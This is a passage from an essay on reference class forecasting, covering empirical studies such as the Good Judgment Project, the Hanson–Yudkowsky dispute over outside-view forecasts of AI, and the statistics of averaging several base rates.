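The experts in the conflict study listed about two analogies per forecast, hardly enough for a reference class. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested larger sets of cases in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. In a study of private equity investments, they found that forming a reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few the decision maker already knew.

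Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* describes investors who expected returns about 50 percent higher from their own deals than from outside deals they considered similar. They lowered their forecasts when they learned of the gap, but we would need the eventual returns to know whether the lower forecasts were more accurate.

Lovallo and colleagues also studied film revenues, a problem that suits comparison cases. McKinsey Quarterly's *Taking the “outside view”* notes that a studio can work out a film's costs from details such as shooting days and locations, but its box-office revenue is harder to predict. Lovallo and colleagues' method, similarity-based forecasting, combines reference class forecasting with judgments about individual cases. It predicted revenues better than regression models did.

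The general idea is to let similar cases count for more without discarding the others. Suppose a forecaster compares a new film with three old ones that earned $40 million, $60 million and $200 million, and rates their similarity as 8, 6 and 2. A similarity-weighted average gives

(8 × 40 + 6 × 60 + 2 × 200)/(8 + 6 + 2) = $67.5 million

The plain average is $100 million, and using only the most similar film gives $40 million. With weights like these, forecasters who disagree about which films belong in the class can include them all and argue about the similarity ratings. But the ratings are still judgments, and someone who wants a high forecast can rate the most successful film as more similar.

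The results for films and conflicts are less contradictory than they look. Film revenues are amounts, so a forecast can sensibly fall between two cases. A strike and a settlement can't be averaged, and two analogies per expert provide little basis for choosing the most common outcome.

A later test of analogies is less informative than it first appears. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a European space mission and asked them to choose, from five options, what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. Without help, 22.6 percent of 53 students chose correctly, compared with 27.3 percent of about 45 students who used a simplified form of structured analogies. Both percentages correspond to about 12 correct answers, so the rise came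 mostly from the smaller number of students using analogies.

The students then discussed the question in groups, and 57.1 percent of the groups were right. That is a large rise, but there were only about eight groups. Most members had also already considered the question twice, and the groups had two hours and internet access. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from the analogies and how much from the discussion or the extra time.

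The wording of a request for analogies can favor one answer too. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", and asked experts with different viewpoints to nominate similar cases. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, found the approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling the target an alarm makes some cases easier to think of than others. People asked for past alarms will probably remember scares that came to nothing, while people asked for past discoveries of environmental damage will probably remember lead in gasoline or the ozone hole. The two groups could follow every later step correctly and still get very different base rates.

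### Training forecasters to use reference classes

Tournaments provide far more forecasts than these experiments do. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. It ran randomized experiments on the thousands of volunteers it recruited to forecast political and economic events.

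In the first year, which began in September 2011, the project randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Forecasters also worked alone, in teams or in other arrangements. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider reference classes (which the project also calls comparison classes), average estimates from different sources, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. The project tested this training again in the second year.

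*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the following average Brier scores for questions open for at least a month. Each cell gives the score without training, then with probability training. The scores are on the doubled scale, from 0 to 2.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
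| Alone, year 1 | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| In teams, year 1 | 0.42 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
| Alone, year 2 | 0.46 → 0.42 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| In teams, year 2 | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.28 | 0.16 → 0.16 |

Training lowered the scores by between 6 and 17 percent in most cells, though second-year teams improved only in the middle period. This is a good result for 45 minutes of training, and random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the improvement. But the training had several components, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reference classes.

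The timing of the gains gives little support to the idea that training helps most when a question has just opened. Mellers and colleagues suggested it might, because training teaches people to consider several reference classes before much news has arrived. But in the first year training helped in all three periods, and in the second year its overall effect was statistically significant only in the middle one.

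The Good Judgment Project later expanded its training into ten guidelines, abbreviated CHAMPS KNOW, where the C stands for comparison classes. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to record which guidelines they used for each forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasts tagged "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best tag.

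That gap is about twice the typical gain from the whole training program, if the scores are on the same scale. Part of it probably comes from differences between the questions. People find it easier to think of a comparison class for a question about the price of gold than for one about a secret negotiation, and a question with a long, regular history may be easier to forecast by any method. People also chose when to apply the tag, and more careful forecasters may have used it more often.

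### Detecting reference classes in what forecasters write

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues also object that people's reports of how they reached a judgment are often wrong. They looked instead at the rationales forecasters wrote alongside their probabilities.

The researchers took 100 questions from a 2019 IARPA tournament and chose two rationales for each, one with a comparison class and one without. They then trained a classifier to tell them apart by their words. Pairing the rationales by question kept the classifier from just learning which topics, such as gold prices, forecasters tend to use base rates for. The most useful words included "year", "last", "average" and "than". The classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a rationale contains a comparison class. One of the researchers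 also graded more than 300 other rationales without seeing these estimates. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.52, so the classifier is informative but makes many mistakes.

The first analysis covers 27,507 rationales by 485 forecasters, all recruited online, in the 2019 tournament. Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of a consensus forecast for the same question on the same day, which adjusts for difficulty. Forecasters whose rationales scored higher for comparison classes tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was 0.18, which accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

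The second analysis uses four years of Good Judgment Project data, with 69,263 forecasts and 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's record in one year). The correlation was 0.32, the highest of any rationale feature examined. Some of the increase may come from the mix of people, since the data include both untrained people working alone and trained teams of superforecasters. Differences between these groups raise the correlation even if comparison classes make no difference within a group.

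In the fourth year, forecasters also ticked a box to report whether they had considered a comparison class. These reports correlated at only 0.29 with the classifier's scores. The classifier's scores predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.33 against 0.15 for the self-reports. This is good reason for caution about the earlier results based on tags. The weak match doesn't show which measure is wrong in a given case, though, since people can consider a base rate without writing it down.

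Length complicates both analyses because longer rationales have more room for a comparison class. In the 2019 data, the classifier's score had a correlation above 0.70 with the number of words, which had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues found that the score predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, so length can't explain the whole result. If the correlation between the score and length was exactly 0.70, the score would have a correlation of about 0.14 with accuracy among forecasters who wrote equally long rationales.

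In an experiment in the fourth year, the project told some forecasters that it would judge them by how well their rationales followed the guidelines. After adjusting for length, this instruction raised the classifier's score for writing about comparison classes by about 0.02, as much as training did. But trained teams judged only in this way had an average standardized accuracy of 0.18 (higher is better), compared with 0.21 for trained teams without the instruction. Across all conditions, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that the instruction improved accuracy by 0.04, less than half the effect of training.

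Superforecasters scored 0.39 in the same year. Their use of comparison classes didn't help distinguish their rationales from those of the teams judged on the guidelines, once other features were taken into account, so mentioning more classes doesn't explain why superforecasters did better. They might have chosen better classes or been better at adjusting the base rate afterwards.

### Scoring the choice between classes

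The classifier detects only that a rationale mentions a reference class, so it can't distinguish between rationales that use different classes. One question in the 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Another pointed to short-range launches in May and expected more tests. Both used past launches, but they chose different classes and drew opposite conclusions.

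North Korea fired several short-range missiles that summer, then tested a medium-range one on 2 October, two days after the question closed. The class of medium-range launches gave the better forecast, but it would have given a worse one if the question had closed a week later. A fair test of how well people choose classes would need many such questions.

Research on clinical trials comes closer to testing the choice of reference class. Pandemic PACT's *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials* describes a project that predicted which COVID-19 treatments and vaccines would advance to the next phase of trials, using a method called a human forest, which combines reference class forecasting with the judgments of a crowd. *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022)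 compares this method with a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into narrower and narrower groups and bases its prediction on the outcomes in the final group, so the algorithm in effect chooses reference classes too.

This kind of comparison can show whether a crowd using reference classes beats an algorithm. But the crowd's score also depends on how the researchers combine people's answers, so a win wouldn't necessarily mean that individuals had chosen good classes.

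A more direct test would give forecasters the same few candidate classes for each question, with the base rate for each, and have them choose one before the outcome is known. Researchers could then score the chosen base rates, without later adjustments, against the rates of randomly picked classes and a plain average of all the candidates. If the rival rates were only five points apart, detecting a difference would take more than a thousand independent questions, compared with the hundred or so in the Starmer example.

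## The dispute over appeals to the outside view

Few people who disagree about reference classes score them against outcomes. Most argue instead, and the argument often turns into what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, calls "reference class tennis". One person names a class that gives the answer they already favored, and the other responds with a class that gives a different answer. Both say they are taking the outside view, but neither can show that their class is the right one.

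Yudkowsky described a dispute over whether advanced AI would bring an abrupt change, often called the singularity, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). A blogger who wrote as taw and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had each proposed a reference class. Yudkowsky added a third to show how easy it was to propose one.

| Proposed by | Class | Members | Forecast |
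|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Prophecies, allegedly all false | Nothing much will happen |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster rate of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy will speed up |
| Yudkowsky | New processes for producing complex designs | The origin of life, the start of human design | Expecting continuity will look far too cautious |

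Yudkowsky complained that people could choose a reference class afterwards to fit any outcome. If a single AI improved itself and overtook everyone, they would say it had been like the origin of life and unlike the invention of farming. If the whole economy accelerated, they would say the opposite. If nothing happened, they would say AI had been like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

### How the argument began

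Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about this on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) quoted Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's view that the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" when people apply both methods equally well. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar ones took.

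Yudkowsky (2005), in a reply under the same title, said there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Hanson had suggested using the class of events that someone predicted while insisting that nothing else was like them. Forecasters could count how many of these events happened, and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposed this class already had a good idea of what it would show. He asked why they shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He described such classes as analogies in "statistical lingerie". Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

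In June 2008 Hanson published a forecast of this kind, *Outside View of Singularity*. He counted four past jumps to faster growth and concluded that another was perhaps overdue. After it, the economy would double every week to month. Early adopters had gained less of an advantage with each jump, so he expected only moderate inequality this time, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He also told readers to "expect to hear excuses why the next singularity is also an exception".

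The class contains only three transitions, which is very few for such a precise forecast. Yudkowsky lists Hanson's doubling times as 34 million years for animal brains, 230,000 years for human hunters, 860 years for farmers and about 15 years for today's economy. Growth therefore became about 148, 267 and 57 times faster at the three transitions. Dividing 15 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of three weeks to three months. But the industrial economy at first took 58 years to double. Using that figure for the last transition reduces the speedup to 15-fold, and the next doubling time could then be as long as a year.

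Yudkowsky replied the same month with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato argues that death is like sleep, and that since sleepers wake, souls must survive death. When his opponent Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light again, but Plato thinks it self-evident that life is like sleeping and waking. Phaecrinon then asks what two people "do from there" if each starts from a class that seems self-evident to them.

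The dialogue is fairer to Hanson's side than this summary suggests. Plato warns that if people are allowed to argue about which class applies, every software manager will claim to belong with the projects that finished on time. Yudkowsky also gives Plato the last word, in which he argues that two people who debate causes may end up agreeing on something foolish, and that either of two conflicting outside views might have been more reliable than what they agreed on.

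Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the dispute in a long series of blog posts and an in-person debate in 2011, and later collected both in a book.

### The case for deferring to a class

The argument that a forecaster should accept the class's answer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasts made from the details of a case tend to be biased, usually toward optimism.
2. The outcomes of past cases already include the delays and failures that planners didn't foresee, so they resist this bias.
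3. People's reasons for calling their own case an exception come from the same detailed thinking, so they are probably biased too.
4. A forecaster should therefore use the class's rate unless there is strong evidence that the new case is different.

Yudkowsky describes an experiment that closely fits the argument for the outside view. Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar tasks in the past, they said they had also finished those one day before the deadline.

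Another experiment he mentions fits less well. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Detailed planning made people too optimistic, but the second group was only a day off, even though nobody had asked them about earlier years.

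It is also unclear what optimism means in a forecast about AI. The students were predicting their own work and wanted to finish it, whereas people who predict an AI takeover are usually not predicting something they plan to do themselves. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly doubted that findings about optimism extend far beyond traditional forecasting.

Hanson's more general reason for distrusting inside views was that errors accumulate quickly when people reason about details. If a scenario needs ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. This is a good reason to discount detailed scenarios, whether hopeful or frightening, but it doesn't help forecasters choose a reference class.

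### Objections to deferring

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the evidence for the outside view comes from tasks people repeat. His 2010 post describes a student who planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. Yudkowsky would predict one day early and offer to bet on it. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls drawn from it. Construction projects are similar, since planners can look up hundreds of earlier overruns. Success in forecasting homework and construction is weak evidence that four jumps in growth over 600 million years are a good guide to AI.

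One commenter thought the focus on homework was a caricature, because Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at political forecasting too. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Tetlock's book, said he would be very suspicious of the result if someone had built the models after the fact. The Good Judgment Project's later results, from forecasts made in advance, support using comparison classes for political questions. But most of the project's questions resolved within months, and many had obvious precedents.

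Another objection is that choosing a class is itself an inside-view judgment. David Manheim, a superforecaster, wrote in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that "Models induce reference classes". For example, someone estimating how long Kim Jong Un will live could use 37-year-old North Korean men, Kim's relatives, or dictators of small countries. A demographer and a political scientist would probably choose differently because they have different ideas about what is likely to kill him.

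This objection is correct, but choosing among a few plausible classes can still leave less room for wishful thinking than writing a scenario from scratch, as it would have for the Channel Tunnel. For AI, forecasts from the rival classes range from "nothing much" to an economy that doubles every few weeks, so a forecaster who must pick one class has almost as much freedom as one who writes a scenario from scratch.

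A forecaster can also assemble a class after the fact to fit a conclusion. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2005 that there is no ready-made list of predictions of unprecedented events. People have to decide what belongs on it, and they tend to remember the cases that suit their argument. The same problem arises when an expert searches through 20 small groups and presents the most alarming one in court. In that case one could correct for the 20 comparisons, but nobody records how many historical analogies a forecaster considered and dropped.

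Hanson replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 post that he had offered much more than one projection and had never tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as a continuum, with outside views relying more on surface features widely known to be useful and inside views relying more on internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end debate, but thought the 2008 post had done so by dismissing counterarguments in advance as excuses. That seems fair, since the warning about excuses would apply equally to good and bad reasons for an exception.

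### "Taboo Outside View"

In *Taboo Outside View* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that "outside view" had come to cover many unrelated methods. His list of things he had heard people call the outside view included reference class forecasting, but also extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds weird. His list for the inside view was just as mixed, and Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive appeared on both lists. Going by his memory of conversations, he felt that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes.

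Kokotajlo's main worry was that people trust other methods called "the outside view" because reference class forecasting has a good reputation. For example, someone might suspect that their friends are biased toward expecting AI soon, add ten years to their own forecast and call this the outside view. But the ten years come from intuition, not from a record of how wrong such forecasts have been. Kokotajlo liked most of the methods people call the outside view or the inside view, and thought even doubting weird claims was sometimes useful. He wanted people to drop both phrases and name the method they were using.

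One commenter had rarely met this confusion, because people usually say which trend or which experts they mean. They preferred to keep the term but say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and thought intellectuals generally rely too little on statistical reasoning. Their example was an argument that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached insect level in the 1970s, and Hans Moravec had made a similar claim in 1988. For decades, clever people had judged very different AI systems to be at insect level. This reference class of past comparisons doesn't give a date for human-level AI, but it is a good reason to distrust the comparison with insects.

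### Yudkowsky's test

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky predicted that people who gave up the phrase "outside view" would do the same thing under the name "reference class forecasting". He proposed that forecasters use that name only if the new case differs from the members of the class no more than the members differ from one another. Otherwise, the class does not apply and the forecaster is only making an analogy.

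Nothing known about Kahneman's curriculum team put it outside the range of the other teams. Its subject, judgment and decision making, was unusual for a high school, but the other teams also had to plan and write a course from scratch, and Fox rated Kahneman's team only slightly below average.

Whether AI belongs in the same class as Hanson's four growth jumps depends on which features one compares. The first jump came from the evolution of animal brains and the last from coal, machines and trade. AI is a product of the industrial economy and in many ways resembles industry more than industry resembles the first brains, so it seems to belong. Yudkowsky thinks the important feature is an AI's ability to redesign itself, which none of the four had, and by that comparison AI does not belong. People who disagree about the class will probably also disagree about which features to compare.

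A forecaster can also pass the test by making the class worse. Suppose three past projects had teams of 10, 12 and 14 people, and the new project has 20. The past teams differ from one another by 2.7 people on average, while the new team differs from them by 8, so the new project fails the test. Now add a past project with a team of 40. The past teams now differ from one another by 15.3 people on average and the new team differs from them by 11, so the new project passes. A mixed class should at least produce a wide range of outcomes, so anyone who uses the test should also report that range.

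Another commenter thought that the homework and AI cases differ only in degree. Even predicting this year's Christmas shopping from past years requires choosing whether to use the last ten years, all of one's adult life or every year since birth. Two classes with different rates can also both seem to fit the same case. Keir Starmer, for example, was not obviously out of place among either postwar prime ministers or landslide winners.

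### Several classes or a better model

Manheim recommends consulting several models rather than searching for one correct class, but his post includes an example in which this wasn't necessary. In August 2020 Tesla's shares cost $1,800, after trading between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year. Manheim considered all stocks, car makers and shares that had risen ninefold in a year, and found none of these classes helpful. He instead used option prices, which reflect how far traders expect a share price to move. He recalls that in tournaments this approach easily beat superforecasters who built their own models from past prices.

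One reader complained that *Multitudinous outside views* shows that a question has many outside views but doesn't explain how to choose between them. Another commenter thought it plausibly much better to combine several weak outside views than to rely on "a single brittle" one. If a forecaster uses five classes and one turns out to be irrelevant, the other four still inform the forecast. This commenter added that a plain average may not be best, because some classes are less applicable than others or overlap too much. Combining classes also won't correct the bias if the forecaster picked all of them to support the same conclusion.

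Manheim thought weights were better than nothing but less important than understanding what causes the outcome. An example in the comments came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where people were predicting whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the 0.3 percent death rate of American women aged 58 and thought a 10 percent chance of death implausibly high. Another replied that most of the risk didn't come from natural causes, so the actuarial table was a poor place to start. They disagreed about how she might die, so a weighted average of the death rates for women and prisoners wouldn't have settled it. Maxwell was alive on that date, as both forecasters had thought likely.

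In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, the commenter who wanted to keep the term also defended it more broadly, arguing that every tournament question also belongs to many classes and good forecasters still do well, so the freedom to choose a class can't always ruin a forecast. This argument is persuasive for ordinary political questions but less so for AI takeovers. Tournament forecasters soon find out when they have chosen badly, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AI takeovers.

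### Checks both sides could accept

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more than their tone suggests. Hanson accepted in 2005 that excluding cases because of their effect on the result can bias that result. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about made-up classes. Both could therefore accept a rule that forecasters define the class in writing before they look at the outcomes, then include every case that fits.

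This would affect taw's class of beliefs in the coming of a new world. The success rate may well be zero if the rule admits only religious prophecies, but it is above zero if the rule admits any prediction that something will transform the world, because the class must then include the physicists who expected an atomic bomb in 1939. Forecasters already know how famous cases like these turned out, so it would be better to have the rule written by someone who doesn't know what the class is for.

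Yudkowsky also suggested listing the events without their labels. Hanson's list then consists of brains that doubled in size, populations that doubled in number and an economy that doubled in output. These are three different quantities, which is easy to miss when they are all called growth. Yudkowsky's own class then contains only two events, with no rates attached.

Hanson suggested examining the track record of the concepts behind a forecast. He meant Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", but one can also test Hanson's growth jumps this way. Someone in 1700 who knew the doubling times up to that point would have seen two speedups, of 148 and 267 times. Dividing the farming economy's 860-year doubling time by those factors gives a next doubling time of three to six years. The industrial economy took 58 years to double at first and takes about 15 now, so that forecast would have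 been 10 to 18 times too fast for the early industrial era and 3 to 5 times too fast for today. A forecast of no change would have been 15 times too slow at first and 57 times too slow today.

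## Averaging several base rates into one forecast

A forecaster working alone can use several reference classes, whereas people who play reference class tennis each insist on one. Kahneman recommended using several in a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. For example, a director's next film can be compared with the director's earlier films or with other films of the same genre, and Kahneman thought there was no single right choice. He credited Flyvbjerg with the advice to look at the statistics for more than one class. If the classes mostly agree, the forecast is probably about right, but if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

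More thinking may show that one of the classes doesn't fit. Often, though, several plausible classes remain and the forecaster still needs one number. Suppose three classes have base rates of 2, 10 and 40 percent. The arithmetic mean is

(2 + 10 + 40)/3 = 17.3 percent

The geometric mean of odds uses each rate's odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The forecaster multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability:

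(2/98 × 10/90 × 40/60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115, and 0.115/1.115 ≈ 10.3 percent

The median, or middle value, is 10 percent.

### What each average assumes

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the classes is right and the forecaster has no idea which. In 300 questions like this, each class would be right for 100. The event would then happen 2 + 10 + 40 = 52 times, or 17.3 percent of the time. A forecaster who thinks one class is more likely to be right can give it more weight and change the weights as evidence comes in.

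The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean on these grounds and adds an argument about consistency. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen. Three experts each give one outcome 50 percent and the other two 25 percent, and each favors a different outcome. The three outcomes are in the same position, so each should get a third, which is what the arithmetic mean gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5 percent, for a total of only 97.5 percent. One commenter proposed rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. The essay's author objected that the forecast for A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

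The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each class's base rate is a noisy estimate of the same probability, as likely to double the true odds as to halve them. Suppose the true probability is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds gives a rate of 18.2 percent, and halving them gives 5.3 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives a forecast of 10 percent, while the arithmetic mean of the rates gives 11.7 percent.

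Even under this assumption, 10.3 percent is probably too low for the classes with rates of 2, 10 and 40 percent, because those rates differ so much that the true odds remain very uncertain. If the errors in the log odds are normally distributed, averaging the probability over that uncertainty gives about 14 percent. The average is higher because the true rate could be much further above 10 percent than below it.

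The median is best if most of the classes are sound but a few may be badly wrong. A commenter on the essay gave the example of ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 percent, which would make the ticket a bargain, but the median is still 1 in 100 million.

Another commenter described a case with similar numbers in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus with a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine calculate a tiny chance from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of SARS-CoV-2 and says 1 in 10. Someone who saw only the estimates couldn't tell whether to trust the tenth person.

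None of these averages works when each class describes a separate influence on the outcome. Suppose 10 percent of all firms fail within a year, as do 25 percent of firms with heavy debts and 25 percent of firms that have just lost their main customer. For a firm with both problems, all three methods give 25 percent. But each problem triples the odds of failure, from 1:9 to 1:3. If each problem triples the odds whether or not the other is present, the odds for this firm are 1:1, or 50 percent. Keir Starmer's landslide and his sinking popularity were also separate influences, though they pushed in opposite directions.

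### Why the choice matters most for rare events

For events of middling probability, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are almost the same. They move far apart when one of the rates is close to zero:

| Two base rates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 40% | 39.6% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% and 10% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

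With two classes, the arithmetic mean is always at least half the higher rate, however small the lower one is, while the geometric mean of odds keeps falling as the lower rate falls. If the event would cost $1 billion, the last row implies an expected loss of about $50 million using the arithmetic mean and $1 million using the geometric mean of odds.

Supporters of the geometric mean say the arithmetic mean throws away information, because including a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives almost the same average as including one of 1 in 100,000. Random error is also lopsided near zero. If the true rate is 2 percent, an estimate can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that such errors push an average of probabilities toward 50 percent. They don't push the median that way or, arguably, the average of log odds.

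*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that one unreliable figure near zero can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero. A tiny probability also doesn't always come from strong evidence. Suppose one expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips an equal chance, about 1 in a million, and another gives one particular sequence a 10 percent chance. The second expert, whose probability is larger, is the one claiming to know something special about the coin.

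A base rate near zero often just means that the class is small. For Starmer, the rate was zero among the six landslide winners, 21 percent across the postwar years and 40 percent in the last decade. The arithmetic mean is 20 percent, but the geometric mean of odds is zero whatever the other two rates are. Partial pooling raised the landslide class's rate to 16 percent. With that change, the arithmetic mean is 26 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 25 percent, so most of the disagreement between the two methods came from treating six cases as proof that the event couldn't happen.

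### Classes that overlap

Those three rates for Starmer rely on overlapping evidence, because the last decade is part of the postwar period and partial pooling used the postwar rate to adjust the landslide rate. Such overlap can distort an average. If a forecaster with rates of 2, 10 and 40 percent adds two near-copies of the 40 percent class, the arithmetic mean rises from 17.3 to 26.4 percent, although the copies contain almost no new information.

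Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, worked through an example in a course on forecasting. The question was whether *Will*, the actor Will Smith's memoir, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in a given week. It had been first the week before and seventh the week before that. Steinhardt collected six weeks of rankings and used four classes of books:

| Position in earlier weeks | In the top 3 the next week | Rate after correction | Weight |
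|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 last week | 5 of 15 | 43% | 51% |
| Top 1 last week | 1 of 5 | 20% | 26% |
| Top 3 last week, top 8 the week before | 1 of 4 | 25% | 18% |
| Top 1 last week, top 8 the week before | 1 of 2 | 50% | 5% |

The correction in the first row adds 10 points to that class's rate because Steinhardt guessed that *Will*, as the previous week's number one, had a better chance than a typical top 3 book. To set the weights, he estimated a variance for each class by combining his guess at how far the class's true rate might be from the probability for *Will* with the noise from having few cases. Each class's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance, so the class with only two cases gets very little weight even though it resembles *Will* most closely. The weighted average is 34 percent.

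This calculation treats the classes as independent, but every number one book is also a top 3 book. Because the "top 3" class already contained much of the same information, Steinhardt gave the "top 1" class less weight and arrived at 36 percent. Halving the weight of the "top 1" class gives the same figure.

There is a formula for this adjustment when a forecaster has two estimates. If their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of r, the weight on the first that gives the smallest expected squared error is

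(σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Averaging only "top 3" and "top 1" with Steinhardt's variances gives "top 1" 34 percent of the weight and "top 3" the rest if their errors are independent. The weight on "top 1" falls to 20 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and it becomes negative if the correlation is above about 0.72. Forecasters rarely know the correlation that precisely, so when one class sits inside another, partial pooling is often a better choice than averaging.

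Adjusting for overlap made little difference for *Will*, moving Steinhardt's forecast by two points. A colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay in the top 3 for a while and that this one was doing especially well. The colleague gave a probability well above 50 percent that the book would make the top 3, and it did.

### Equal or unequal weights

The other weights on the *Will* classes made little difference either. A plain average of the four corrected rates is 35 percent, and the weighted average is 34 percent. Research on economic and business forecasts has found something similar for decades. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, reports that a simple average often outperforms more complicated weighting schemes. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights that reflect each source's past accuracy ought to do better.

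Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain it by pointing out that forecasters have to estimate the best weights, and the estimates contain errors of their own. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased and have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the first is 0.6, which gives a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only about 4 percent worse. An error in the weight adds this much to the combined variance, on average, if it is unrelated to the current forecasts:

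variance of the estimated weight × variance of the gap between the forecasts

If the estimated weight typically misses the best weight by 0.15, this adds 0.15² × 2.5 = 0.056. The total is 0.656, which is worse than equal weights. Equal weights do better whenever the typical miss is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half, which is 0.1 here. If the errors are normally distributed, getting the miss below 0.1 takes about two dozen past forecasts from each source. If the best weight were 0.55, the miss would have to be below 0.05, which would take about a hundred.

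Estimated weights can also go out of date if the process being forecast changes, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes. Even someone who knows the best weights exactly may gain little from them under realistic conditions, according to a result by Elliott and Liao cited in *From Many Models, One* (2025).

The choice of weights can matter even when the chosen weights fail to beat equal weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that noise in the underlying forecasting models can hide even large differences between two sets of weights.

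Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. According to a commenter on the essay *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Monteith and colleagues (2011) asked why this method tends to do worse than cruder ones in tests. They concluded that it allows for uncertainty about which model is right but still assumes that only one of them is. With enough data, it puts nearly all the weight on one model, even if a mixture would predict better. A version that compared mixtures of models did better in their tests. The arithmetic mean of base rates relies on the same assumption, which is often doubtful because, for example, a film can resemble both the director's earlier work and other films in its genre.

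Equal weights fail when one source is much better than the rest. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) points out that a simple average cannot give more weight to a consistently more accurate model. If two forecasts are unbiased and have independent errors, their simple average is worse than the better forecast alone when the other forecast's error variance is more than three times as large.

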